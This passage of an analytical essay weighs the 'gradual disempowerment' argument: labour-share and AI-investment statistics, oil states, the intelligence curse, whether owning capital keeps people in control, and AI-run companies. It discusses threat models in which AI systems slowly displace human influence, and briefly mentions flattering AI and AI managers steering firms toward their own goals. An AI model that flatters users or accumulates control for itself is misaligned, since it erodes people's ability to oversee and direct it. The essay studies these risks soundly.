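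States similarly need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to find people to staff his police. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

Explicit influence and implicit alignment overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott likewise depends on customers having money to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect displacement to weaken both.

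### The American figures

Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy of people producing things for other people, and two US statistics support this picture. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers receive about 60% of GDP, a share the researchers describe as remarkably stable for over a century.

The spending figure is still accurate. YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), which republishes official data, gives 68.2% for September 2025, almost the same as a year earlier and above the long-term average of 64.4%.

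The paper's 60% figure for labour looks out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of output at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. This series covers only businesses outside farming, so it can't be compared directly with the 60% figure. But a measure of the whole economy is also low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive under half of national income over 2026, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929.

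Most of the period since 2000 came before ChatGPT, so AI contributed only late, if at all. The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and more recently to automation and potentially AI.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce what households can buy, unless redistribution reaches an unprecedented scale. Yet the labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, and consumer spending remains above its long-term average as a share of GDP. Households also live on dividends, pensions, benefits and borrowing. However, Fortune (2026) reported in February that wealthier households, which had gained from the stock market, accounted for much of the spending. Demand can therefore still come from people while a smaller group of them directs it.

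### Whether AI spending now drives growth

A stable share of GDP could hide a change in what makes the economy grow. Economists disagree about how much AI contributes, partly because national accounts have no separate entry for it and partly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. GlobeSt (2026) reports an estimate that AI contributed about 0.9 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, just under 40% of the total. Subtracting imported equipment reduces that to between 0.4 and 0.5 points. Fortune gives an estimate of only 0.3 points out of 2.5 for the same period.

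Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Consumer spending contributed 0.95 points that quarter, according to the May estimate in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (FRED, 2026). AI spending's contribution was therefore not far behind that of all consumer spending, though subtracting imports widens the gap.

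Growth then accelerated to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment before consumer spending among the contributors. The first estimate was 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to AI construction and software as well as to consumers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and consumer spending at 3.8%. Since consumer spending is about 68% of the economy, its 3.8% growth alone would add about 2.6 points. Consumer spending still accounts for much of the growth, but investment now rivals it, and AI is a large part of that investment.

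This doesn't mean the economy has begun to serve machines, because companies build data centres expecting customers to pay for what the computers do, and those customers are still mostly people or firms that sell to people. It would be different if AI-run firms sold mainly to each other. A milder form of competition for resources may already exist. Rainey reports that home building fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres squeezed it out, though high borrowing costs may also have contributed.

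### Why firms would hand over the work

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures on firms to replace people. The most familiar is competition. If AI makes faster and better decisions about stock, prices and investment, a company that insists on human approval of each decision will lose business to one that doesn't. This pressure depends on the AI doing the job well. Klarna's return to hiring shows that competition can also push work back to people, though this will happen less often as agents improve.

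Employers can also copy AI workers, which lets them expand an AI workforce faster than a human one. An experienced accountant takes years to train, but a company can run a thousand copies of an AI accountant as soon as it has the computing power. The copies work through the night, and one update improves them all. Companies have to pay for the computers, however, and spending on them has surged. A mistake in one copy is also likely to appear in all of them.

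Regulation and tax add to the advantage. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, working hours and safety, and an American employer also pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages. No equivalent charge applies to an agent that does the same work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that governments usually tax labour more heavily than capital, and that an AI model counts as capital even when it does a worker's job. They propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use, to reduce the difference. Whether or not that is a good tax, this pressure comes from policy, and governments could remove it.

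The last pressure comes from expectations about AI. A student who thinks AI will soon translate everything has less reason to learn Japanese, and a firm that thinks the same has less reason to train translators. The resulting shortage of translators is then another reason to use AI. The fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with this, because firms that stop hiring junior workers also stop training future senior ones. But employment would also fall if AI had simply taken over the junior workers' current tasks.

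Together, these pressures are convincing evidence that agents will keep displacing people wherever the agents are good enough, but they don't show that people will lose control as a result. For example, a bakery that replaces its bookkeeper with an agent still has to sell bread that people want.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The harm would depend on whether people become poor or only lose economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where people keep their wealth, and may become richer, but have a shrinking share of economic influence. Suppose people's spending fell from 70% of the economy to 10% while the economy grew tenfold. They could buy about 43% more than before, but 90% of output would go to other purposes. Economic statistics would look excellent, so few people would have an obvious reason to complain.

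In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. AI operations might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing expensive even as entertainment becomes almost free. Suppliers might stop providing goods that only people use. Markets might also move too fast for people to take part in or governments to regulate.

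People could move from one condition to the other without much warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. At first, cheap machine work makes the tasks that still require people more valuable. Once too few of those tasks remain, workers compete for them and pay falls. Rising wages would therefore fit both this model and the optimistic view that automation makes workers better off, so they wouldn't show which was right.

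### Whether institutions serve people now

The argument begins from the vague claim that present institutions are "fairly aligned". *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, briefly defends this claim by arguing that although institutions have fought wars and caused pollution, humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived over time.

The argument is reasonable as a claim about living standards, but evidence on political influence is less encouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 with opinion polls. After they accounted for the preferences of rich citizens and organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on whether the government adopted a policy. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed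 the data and found that rich and middle-class Americans agreed on about 90% of the policies. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Middle-class Americans therefore got the policies they wanted nearly as often as the rich, but perhaps often because the rich wanted the same thing, in which case they were served without having control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue about a change in how well institutions serve people, so their argument doesn't require institutions to serve people well today. A government that often ignores its citizens could still ignore them more. But if institutions already serve people poorly, the argument is weaker, since people would have less influence to lose and AI would explain less of the poor service. Any drift would also be harder to detect. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a good external standard for measuring how well an economy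 or a state serves people.

### Whether influence comes from being needed

The argument centres on the link between need and influence, but people gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse. The cotton economy of the American South depended on enslaved workers, yet the region's courts and legislatures served the slave owners, who could take the work by force.

Refusal can be very powerful. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania fell in December 1989 once the army stopped defending it. Kulveit and colleagues regard rulers' dependence on soldiers and police officers as an important limit on their power, since soldiers and police officers can disobey an order to shoot. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit even in a country where most people still had jobs. The loss of soldiers' jobs may therefore matter more to political freedom than the loss of far more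 office jobs.

Pensioners show that people can also have influence without working. Since 2011, the British government has generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, and parties hesitate to change this "triple lock". Pensioners vote at high rates. In the 2024 American election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners also own property, have younger relatives who care what happens to them, and belong to a group that most voters expect to join.

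This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which people lose their influence when they stop producing. But pensioners live in a society that still needs most of its other members. Working people pay the taxes that fund pensions, count the votes and staff the courts. If the government cancelled an election to save money on pensions, people whose work it needs would resist. The example of pensioners therefore shows that one group can keep its influence after it stops working, but not that everyone could do so at once.

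Kulveit and colleagues are right that being needed by institutions protects people, but votes and legal rights can also protect people whom nobody needs, as long as officials obey the rules. It is uncertain how long officials would obey the rules if nobody could impose consequences for breaking them.

### States that live on oil

Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for governments that can fund themselves with income from a resource such as oil, without taxing their people. These states are the closest thing to a natural experiment for this argument. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should listen less.

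Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he accounted for income and other differences, and the pattern held outside the Middle East. Reliance on oil at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait went with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports didn't. Ross found some support for several explanations. Governments can use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for police and soldiers. Oil can also make a country rich without moving people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise.

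Such comparisons can mislead because oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore looked at changes within countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They tested whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on resources, and compared its path with those of resource-poor neighbours. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

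Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect of oil wealth changed partway through the long period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profits themselves, and oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely only after that. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it fits the theory, since a government can become independent of its taxpayers only if it receives the money. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing line after seeing the long-run result, so the finding is less secure than if they had predicted it.

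All these studies mainly measure whether a country is democratic, not whether it looks after its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the two can differ. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues, who also compare AI to oil, write that most citizens of states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

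The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared the two countries, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising spent money to prevent one, while other rulers kept the money. Oman provided schools and hospitals even though it didn't need its people's taxes, which is evidence against the theory that states serve their people only when those people are economically useful. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is less reassuring about AI, because automated surveillance could reduce the threat of revolt.

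Workers in the Gulf also complicate the argument. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political influence. Citizens receive secure public jobs and generous benefits, even though the economy needs the foreigners' work and could manage without much of the citizens'. How well the state treats people there evidently depends more on whether they are citizens than on how useful they are.

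Even the richest oil states still need people to run their ministries, guard their palaces and pump their oil. Their dependence on people has fallen much less than it would in the AI scenario, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if that dependence almost disappeared.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. They predict a similar curse from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any human job. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies offer free meals and do their employees' laundry because skilled employees are hard to replace. Governments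 build schools because educated citizens pay more tax. If AI does the work, companies and governments lose this reason to look after people.

Proponents of this argument reply to the common objection that people will always want some human workers, such as teachers. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but that preference keeps teachers employed only if someone pays for the school. A government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without jobs can't pay instead.

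Drago and Laine differ from Kulveit and colleagues over who ends up with the power. In Drago and Laine's argument it goes mostly to other people, at least for a while: the owners of AI companies, landlords, energy suppliers and governments. Kulveit and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that nobody holds it, because the systems have become too fast and complicated for anyone to direct. A world in which 1,000 people control everything would be fully the outcome Drago and Laine fear, but would only partly match humanity's loss of influence as Kulveit and colleagues describe it.

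*The Intelligence Curse* argues that the curse of AI is likely to be stronger than that of oil. A sensible ruler of an oil state prepares for the day when the oil runs out and he needs productive citizens again, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do, but AI doesn't run out. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs. Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt has produced welfare states in the Gulf, but doubt that these are stable, since a ruler who gave way under pressure can return to repression when the pressure eases.

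But AI differs from oil in ways that weaken the comparison. A country's rivals can't make their own oil, but a company with a good AI model has competitors who may soon offer one that is as good or cheaper. If competition drives prices down, much of the benefit goes to customers. The profits could also go to companies in a few countries, and most other governments would then lose tax revenue without gaining any rents. Both possibilities make it less likely that AI will finance governments as oil does, though neither guarantees that ordinary people keep their influence.

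Existing institutions may matter even more. Drago and Laine themselves cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. In Norway, the best-known example, about 30% of government revenue comes from oil, and the country has saved a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets a similar share of its revenue, about a third, from mining, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. It also has far less resource income per person and has suffered long wars, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of institutions. It does show that the share of revenue from resources can't by itself predict how a government treats its people.

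Drago and Laine treat Norway as a rare success that few countries could copy. That may be too pessimistic about rich democracies, which already have working courts and tax authorities before AI provides much of their revenue. But Norway has never had to do without its workers, since its oil money arrived in an economy where most adults had jobs and paid tax. Its experience is therefore evidence about whether a democracy can handle sudden wealth, but not about whether one can survive after its citizens have lost their economic importance.

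### Bad incentives and damage that spreads

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Markets already reward some products for being addictive, and a system that can test thousands of versions will probably find a more addictive one than a human designer would. The claim is plausible where success has a simple measure, such as hours watched. It is weaker where people currently do the harm themselves and an AI might decline to. For example, an employee may falsify safety records because he needs the income from his job, and an AI agent has no such need. How agents behave in such cases depends on their training, so the argument alone can't show whether they would decline.

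Their claim that damage spreads between institutions answers the objection that governments could correct the economy. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves poverty, but the government no longer depends on its citizens for money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's prosperity now depends on the government remaining willing to pay.

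The danger is real, but they give more attention to damage than to repair. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence politicians and public opinion. Doctors, courts and governments eventually defeated much of that effort, and smoking among American adults fell from 42% in 1965 to around 11%. Institutions can correct each other, though slowly and after great harm. It is unclear whether they still could if AI weakened several of them at once.

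### If one claim fails

Part of the argument can hold even if some of its claims are false. If institutions already serve people badly, they could still get worse. If AI is no better than people at pursuing harmful incentives, institutions may still drift away from serving people as they need them less, though probably more slowly. If the damage doesn't spread from the economy to government, people might lose economic influence but keep governments that could compensate them. And if the final catastrophe never comes, because societies resist in time or machines leave people enough to live on, relative disempowerment could still be a serious loss.

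The argument depends on the claim that people lose influence when institutions stop needing them. Without it, only familiar concerns about unemployment and inequality remain, and governments know several ways to address those. The evidence for this claim is also the most mixed. The effects of oil wealth since the 1970s support it for authoritarian states, where people had few other protections. In democracies, pensioners and the citizens of oil-rich Norway have kept their influence, which counts against the claim, although both groups live in societies that still depend on workers.

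The gradual disempowerment argument is therefore strongest for countries where people already have little say. In established democracies, displacement would remove one of the reasons institutions serve people. People there would have to rely more on votes, courts and property, possibly including shares in the machines, and no society has yet relied on those alone.

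## Whether owning the machines would keep people in control

Shares in the machines could do for everyone what savings do for a retired engineer, who has no job but can still pay for what she wants. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes this reply to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If AI does all the work, wages disappear and income goes to the owners of capital, such as companies, land, computers and robots.
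2. People own the capital today, and automation doesn't by itself transfer it to machines.
3. AI advisers can invest people's money as well as any machine could, so people's wealth keeps up with the economy.
4. Producers therefore go on making what people will pay for, even though nobody works.

Competition may force an owner to let AI run her business unsupervised, but she wouldn't have to give up the profits. Davidson also considers the case where AI systems earn wages. Companies can build more computers quickly, so new copies would compete for work until an AI's wage barely covered its running costs and left nothing to save. If some AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

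Davidson acknowledges that none of this would protect someone who owns nothing. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. In what he calls rough notes, he guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those outcomes. He reasons that the few dozen people who lead the American and Chinese governments and the largest AI companies would, with truthful AI advisers, see their own disempowerment coming and could agree to prevent it.

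### The exchange with the paper's authors

People's wealth can keep up with the economy only if they can buy the parts that grow. A reply on Kulveit's behalf said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advisers. The economist Philip Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could buy into xAI directly but an American retirement saver couldn't. Anthropic has since filed to go public, so such barriers can fall, but by then earlier investors have had years of growth that other people couldn't share in.

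Another participant objected that the same laws restrict AI systems at least as strictly as people. An AI inside a successful company might copy itself and reinvest, but nobody in the exchange explained why it would grow richer than people with the same access and equally good AI advice. Davidson's argument is stronger here. Restricted access produces the concentration of power he predicts by making some people richer than others, without making machines richer than people.

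Kulveit argued that people who live on property alone depend more heavily on the state, because the state enforces ownership. Davidson asked how they could depend on it more, since property already relies completely on the state. The answer was that a worker can live on her wages if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That seems right, and the danger doesn't require misaligned AI, because an ordinary government short of money could take the property.

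People might also own income without controlling how it is spent. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects in the king's name, but Parliament decides what happens to the money. One commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. The example shows that a title to income can outlast control over it, but it is weak evidence that the holder wouldn't notice losing that control.

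Davidson expects owners to keep control of culture as well, because even if AI systems produce most films, news and arguments, people with money will choose among them. Kulveit replied that culture shapes the preferences that guide those choices. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But a company that owns such a system may earn more by holding people's attention than by improving their judgement, as already happens with clickbait. An owner whose attention is held in this way could keep control of her money while losing some of her agency.

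This effect may have a limit. One commenter suggested that a small budget can buy material that is almost as engaging as possible. If so, groups that oppose handing power to AI could compete with much richer rivals.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that powerful people would act to keep control. A ruler might accept a bargain that keeps him rich for a century and then leaves everything to his AI, and each ruler who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same. Rivals who would all gain from an agreement may fail to agree on how to divide the gain. Davidson would attribute much of this to misalignment, because an aligned AI would look after its principal's long-term interests. One of the paper's authors replied that competition could lead people to use less aligned AI even when they knew how to build something better. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether to call the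 outcome a technical failure or a social one.

Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, companies could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI, because customers prefer it and the truth makes the companies look bad. He still thinks this unlikely, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it. But Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them, which makes the scenario easier to believe.

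### Why landowners lost their lead

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues that people could own all the capital at the start and still lose their lead. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years as factories and railways became more valuable than farmland. They could have spread their money across the new industries, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which began with a small loan and never needed much outside money.

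Landowners also couldn't capture the full value of their land. They could set a farmer's rent based on what they knew a field would yield. But an industrialist knew far better than they did what a factory on the same land would earn, so he kept much of the gain and reinvested it. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way.

Even if the original owners lose only 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they keep 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of it after *n* rounds, which is about half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers usually capture far more than 1%, and faster growth makes each round shorter.

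One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, and few of their descendants live on rent from land.

A stronger reply is that industrialists enriched themselves, whereas aligned AI would enrich its owners. If aristocrats with a tenth of the capital had also had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to their interests, they might have kept that share. Industrialists could also legally own what they built, which AI agents can't. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build agents that work for themselves, though he fears that firms will gradually give agents more autonomy. The history he cites is therefore good evidence that today's owners may lose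 ground to newcomers, but weaker evidence that those newcomers will be machines.

### Owners and managers

Finally, Millidge argues that investors have little control over the companies they own, which economists have long known. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough to direct the business. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of 1% of its stock. Someone with so small a stake gains almost nothing by studying how the managers run the railroad.

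In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the costs of having managers run a firm for its owners. Owners pay to monitor managers, managers pay to show they are trustworthy, and some loss remains that neither can remove cheaply.

Shareholders still have real powers. They elect directors, receive dividends, and can sue directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense. They can also sell their shares, and a low share price may attract someone who will buy the company and replace its managers. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board because much larger funds supported it.

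Ownership is sometimes more concentrated. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer found in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999) that only 36% of large firms in 27 rich economies had no controlling shareholder. A shareholder's control can also exceed their ownership. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has most of the votes at Meta but only a small part of the shares.

Ordinary shareholders therefore have fairly good control over one goal, earning a return, but little say over how the company earns it. Millidge expects AI managers to widen this gap because they would know more than their investors, act faster and coordinate better with one another. Investors could use AI to check the managers, but this would help only if that AI were about as capable as the managers and loyal to the investors. Investors would also still need courts that enforced their votes.

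### An illustration of unequal growth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that machines own wealth in their own right and it grows by 20% a year. Human-held wealth earns the same return but grows by only 15%, because its owners spend the rest. After *t* years the ratio of human to machine wealth is its starting value multiplied by

(1.15 / 1.20)<sup>*t*</sup>,

which halves about every 16 years. People would have nearly ten times their original wealth by then, and machines nearly twenty times theirs. If people started with 99% of all wealth, machines would catch up after about 108 years.

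Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. If people spent less and their wealth grew by 19% a year, the ratio would take about 83 years to halve. An annual tax of about 4.2% on machine-held wealth would stop the decline, even if the government gave none of the money to people. If machines owned nothing, the calculation wouldn't apply.

### Whether a machine can own anything

An AI agent can already run a business that it doesn't own. An agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened as an experiment in April 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). An agent could also keep money without legal permission, in a cryptocurrency wallet or through a person who lent it a bank account. But courts wouldn't protect its claim to that money, and buying a power station that way would be difficult.

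Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, is considering a type of company whose legally recognised manager could be an AI agent. Stan (2026) reports in *Delaware AIC* that the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would at first confine these companies to a supervised trial. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members in each chamber, and Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it by 19 November.

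John Nay, who runs an AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, make the case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They argue that a legal identity gives courts a clear target for damages and makes an agent's conduct traceable. However, the draft would exempt many of the companies' filings from the state's freedom of information law, so regulators might be able to trace that conduct when the public couldn't.

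Argentina's proposal goes further by making human shareholders optional. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that existing law doesn't recognise a company without people behind it. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to change this, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Under the bill, a "non-human corporation" could hold assets and sign contracts.

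Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the plan's most autonomous form of company would need a human representative for acts that require a signature and, when it is founded, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. But neither of these people has to own the company. A company with no shareholders could accumulate profits that belonged to no person, as the illustration above requires.

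*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. Its AI manager would hold a digital key for spending the company's money and could give other agents limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Each action would leave a signed record traceable to the company and its owners.

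The design keeps wealth under human ownership, but Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to pursue goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers, because companies whose agents pursue conflicting goals would waste money and fail. Arbel and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the threat of damages can influence a company with stable goals. But it weakens the argument that ownership would keep people in control, because people could hold all the shares while their companies worked towards the managers' goals.

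### A human economy and a machine economy

Economists call an economy "dual" when it has two sectors that work differently but affect each other. In Arthur Lewis's 1954 model, the sectors were traditional farming and modern industry. With AI, they could be a human economy and one in which machines earn, invest and buy for themselves.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, provide a way to do the accounting. They treat income kept by autonomous AI in the same way as income paid to foreign investors, because its effect on inequality among a country's people is the same. If wages make up a share *w* of all income, and machines keep a fraction *m* of the rest, people's share before taxes and benefits is

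*w* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*).

If machines keep a fifth of non-wage income, people receive 90% of all income when wages are half of the total, and 80% when wages have disappeared. If machines keep nothing, people receive everything at any level of automation, as Davidson argues. Wages don't depend on the share machines keep, so once wages are gone, any increase in that share reduces people's income more.

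The effect on people also depends on how closely the two sectors are connected. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether they were designed and by how "permeable" they are to the human economy. If agents traded only credits for computing time among themselves, a crash might not affect the price of bread. In a permeable economy, agents with money could bid against people for land and energy, and their losses could reduce people's savings. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to produce a vast, highly permeable agent economy that nobody planned, and recommend designing its markets deliberately.

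### Humanity and most people

Even if machines never own anything, people's ownership of capital would keep humanity as a whole in control but not most individuals, because most people own little capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated. In Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all shares held by households, and the poorer half own about 1%. Worldwide, the poorer half of adults own about 2% of all wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*.

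Good AI advisers wouldn't change this. If everyone's adviser were equally good, everyone would earn similar returns, and existing shares of wealth would tend to stay fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses this prospect. Davidson's argument relies on equal access to good investment to keep machines from overtaking people, but with equal returns and no wages, poor people would have no way to catch up with rich ones.

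The same problem arises between countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models countries that own automation and countries that import it. In the importing countries, ownership of capital gradually moves abroad, and a wealth tax on residents doesn't cover it. Most of the world's people live in countries without a leading AI company, so even if people own the machines, the owners may be foreigners.

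Trammell argues that if AI automates all work, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the assumptions behind that conclusion, including those about how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors. Governments could also distribute the capital itself. Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision each year.

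An endowment like this would spread income more effectively than it would spread control. If about 340 million Americans owned equal shares of every company, nobody would own enough to direct any of them, and the AI managers would have even more freedom than the managers Berle and Means described. A public fund could vote on everyone's behalf, as Norway's oil fund does with its shares, but people would then control the companies only as far as they controlled the fund.

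## The argument that productivity gives people more control

Few people will ever direct a company through their shares, but nearly everyone decides what to buy, whom to hire and when to complain. Many defenders of delegation start from these everyday decisions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Agents make goods, expertise and people's own time cheaper.
2. When the means become cheaper, people can achieve more of their goals.
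3. Control consists in setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them.

If all three premises are true, agents give people more control even while displacing them. Washing machines took over most of the work of laundry, and nobody thinks their owners lost control over whether they have clean clothes. The third premise only restates the definition of control, as long as people can still change their goals. The dispute is therefore about how much agents lower costs and which goals this makes easier to reach.

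### Transaction costs

The most developed version of the argument comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 he asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and answered that using a market is expensive. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen to markets if AI agents did most of this work for almost nothing.

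A customer may have the right to switch suppliers, haggle or demand a refund, but to use it she has to search, compare, explain her situation and chase replies. If the expected gain isn't worth the effort, she sensibly gives up and gets no benefit from the right. An agent that does the work for a few cents makes the right worth using. She can then reach goals that were previously too much trouble, even though the law hasn't changed.

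*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again to a new one. An assistant that knew her finances could explain them to ten preparers in a minute. Even if she never switched, her current preparer would have more reason to treat her well.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make more tasks "worth doing". An agent looking for a holiday rental can negotiate with many landlords at once, start a year and a half ahead, and continue after repeated refusals. It can also make up for a user's inexperience. Someone who buys a home once a decade usually faces professionals who trade every day, and many people choose phone contracts that don't match their usage. An agent could use data from millions of earlier transactions and choose a suitable contract.

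This argument depends on the agent working for its user. In a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents as "our faithful representatives".

### A refund of $60

Suppose a shop delivers a broken lamp and refuses to refund the $60 price. The buyer could gather her receipts and photographs, write to the shop and take the case to a small claims court. She thinks this would take three hours, values her time at $25 an hour, and puts her chance of success at 60%. A claim is worth making if

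*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the amount at stake and *c* the cost of trying. Her expected refund is 0.6 × $60, or $36, and the effort would cost her $75. She gives up, as she would with any claim below $125.

If an agent does the paperwork for $1 and ten minutes of her time, the claim costs her about $5 and leaves an expected gain of $31. Any claim above $9 is then worth making. These figures exclude the time she would need to check what the agent wrote.

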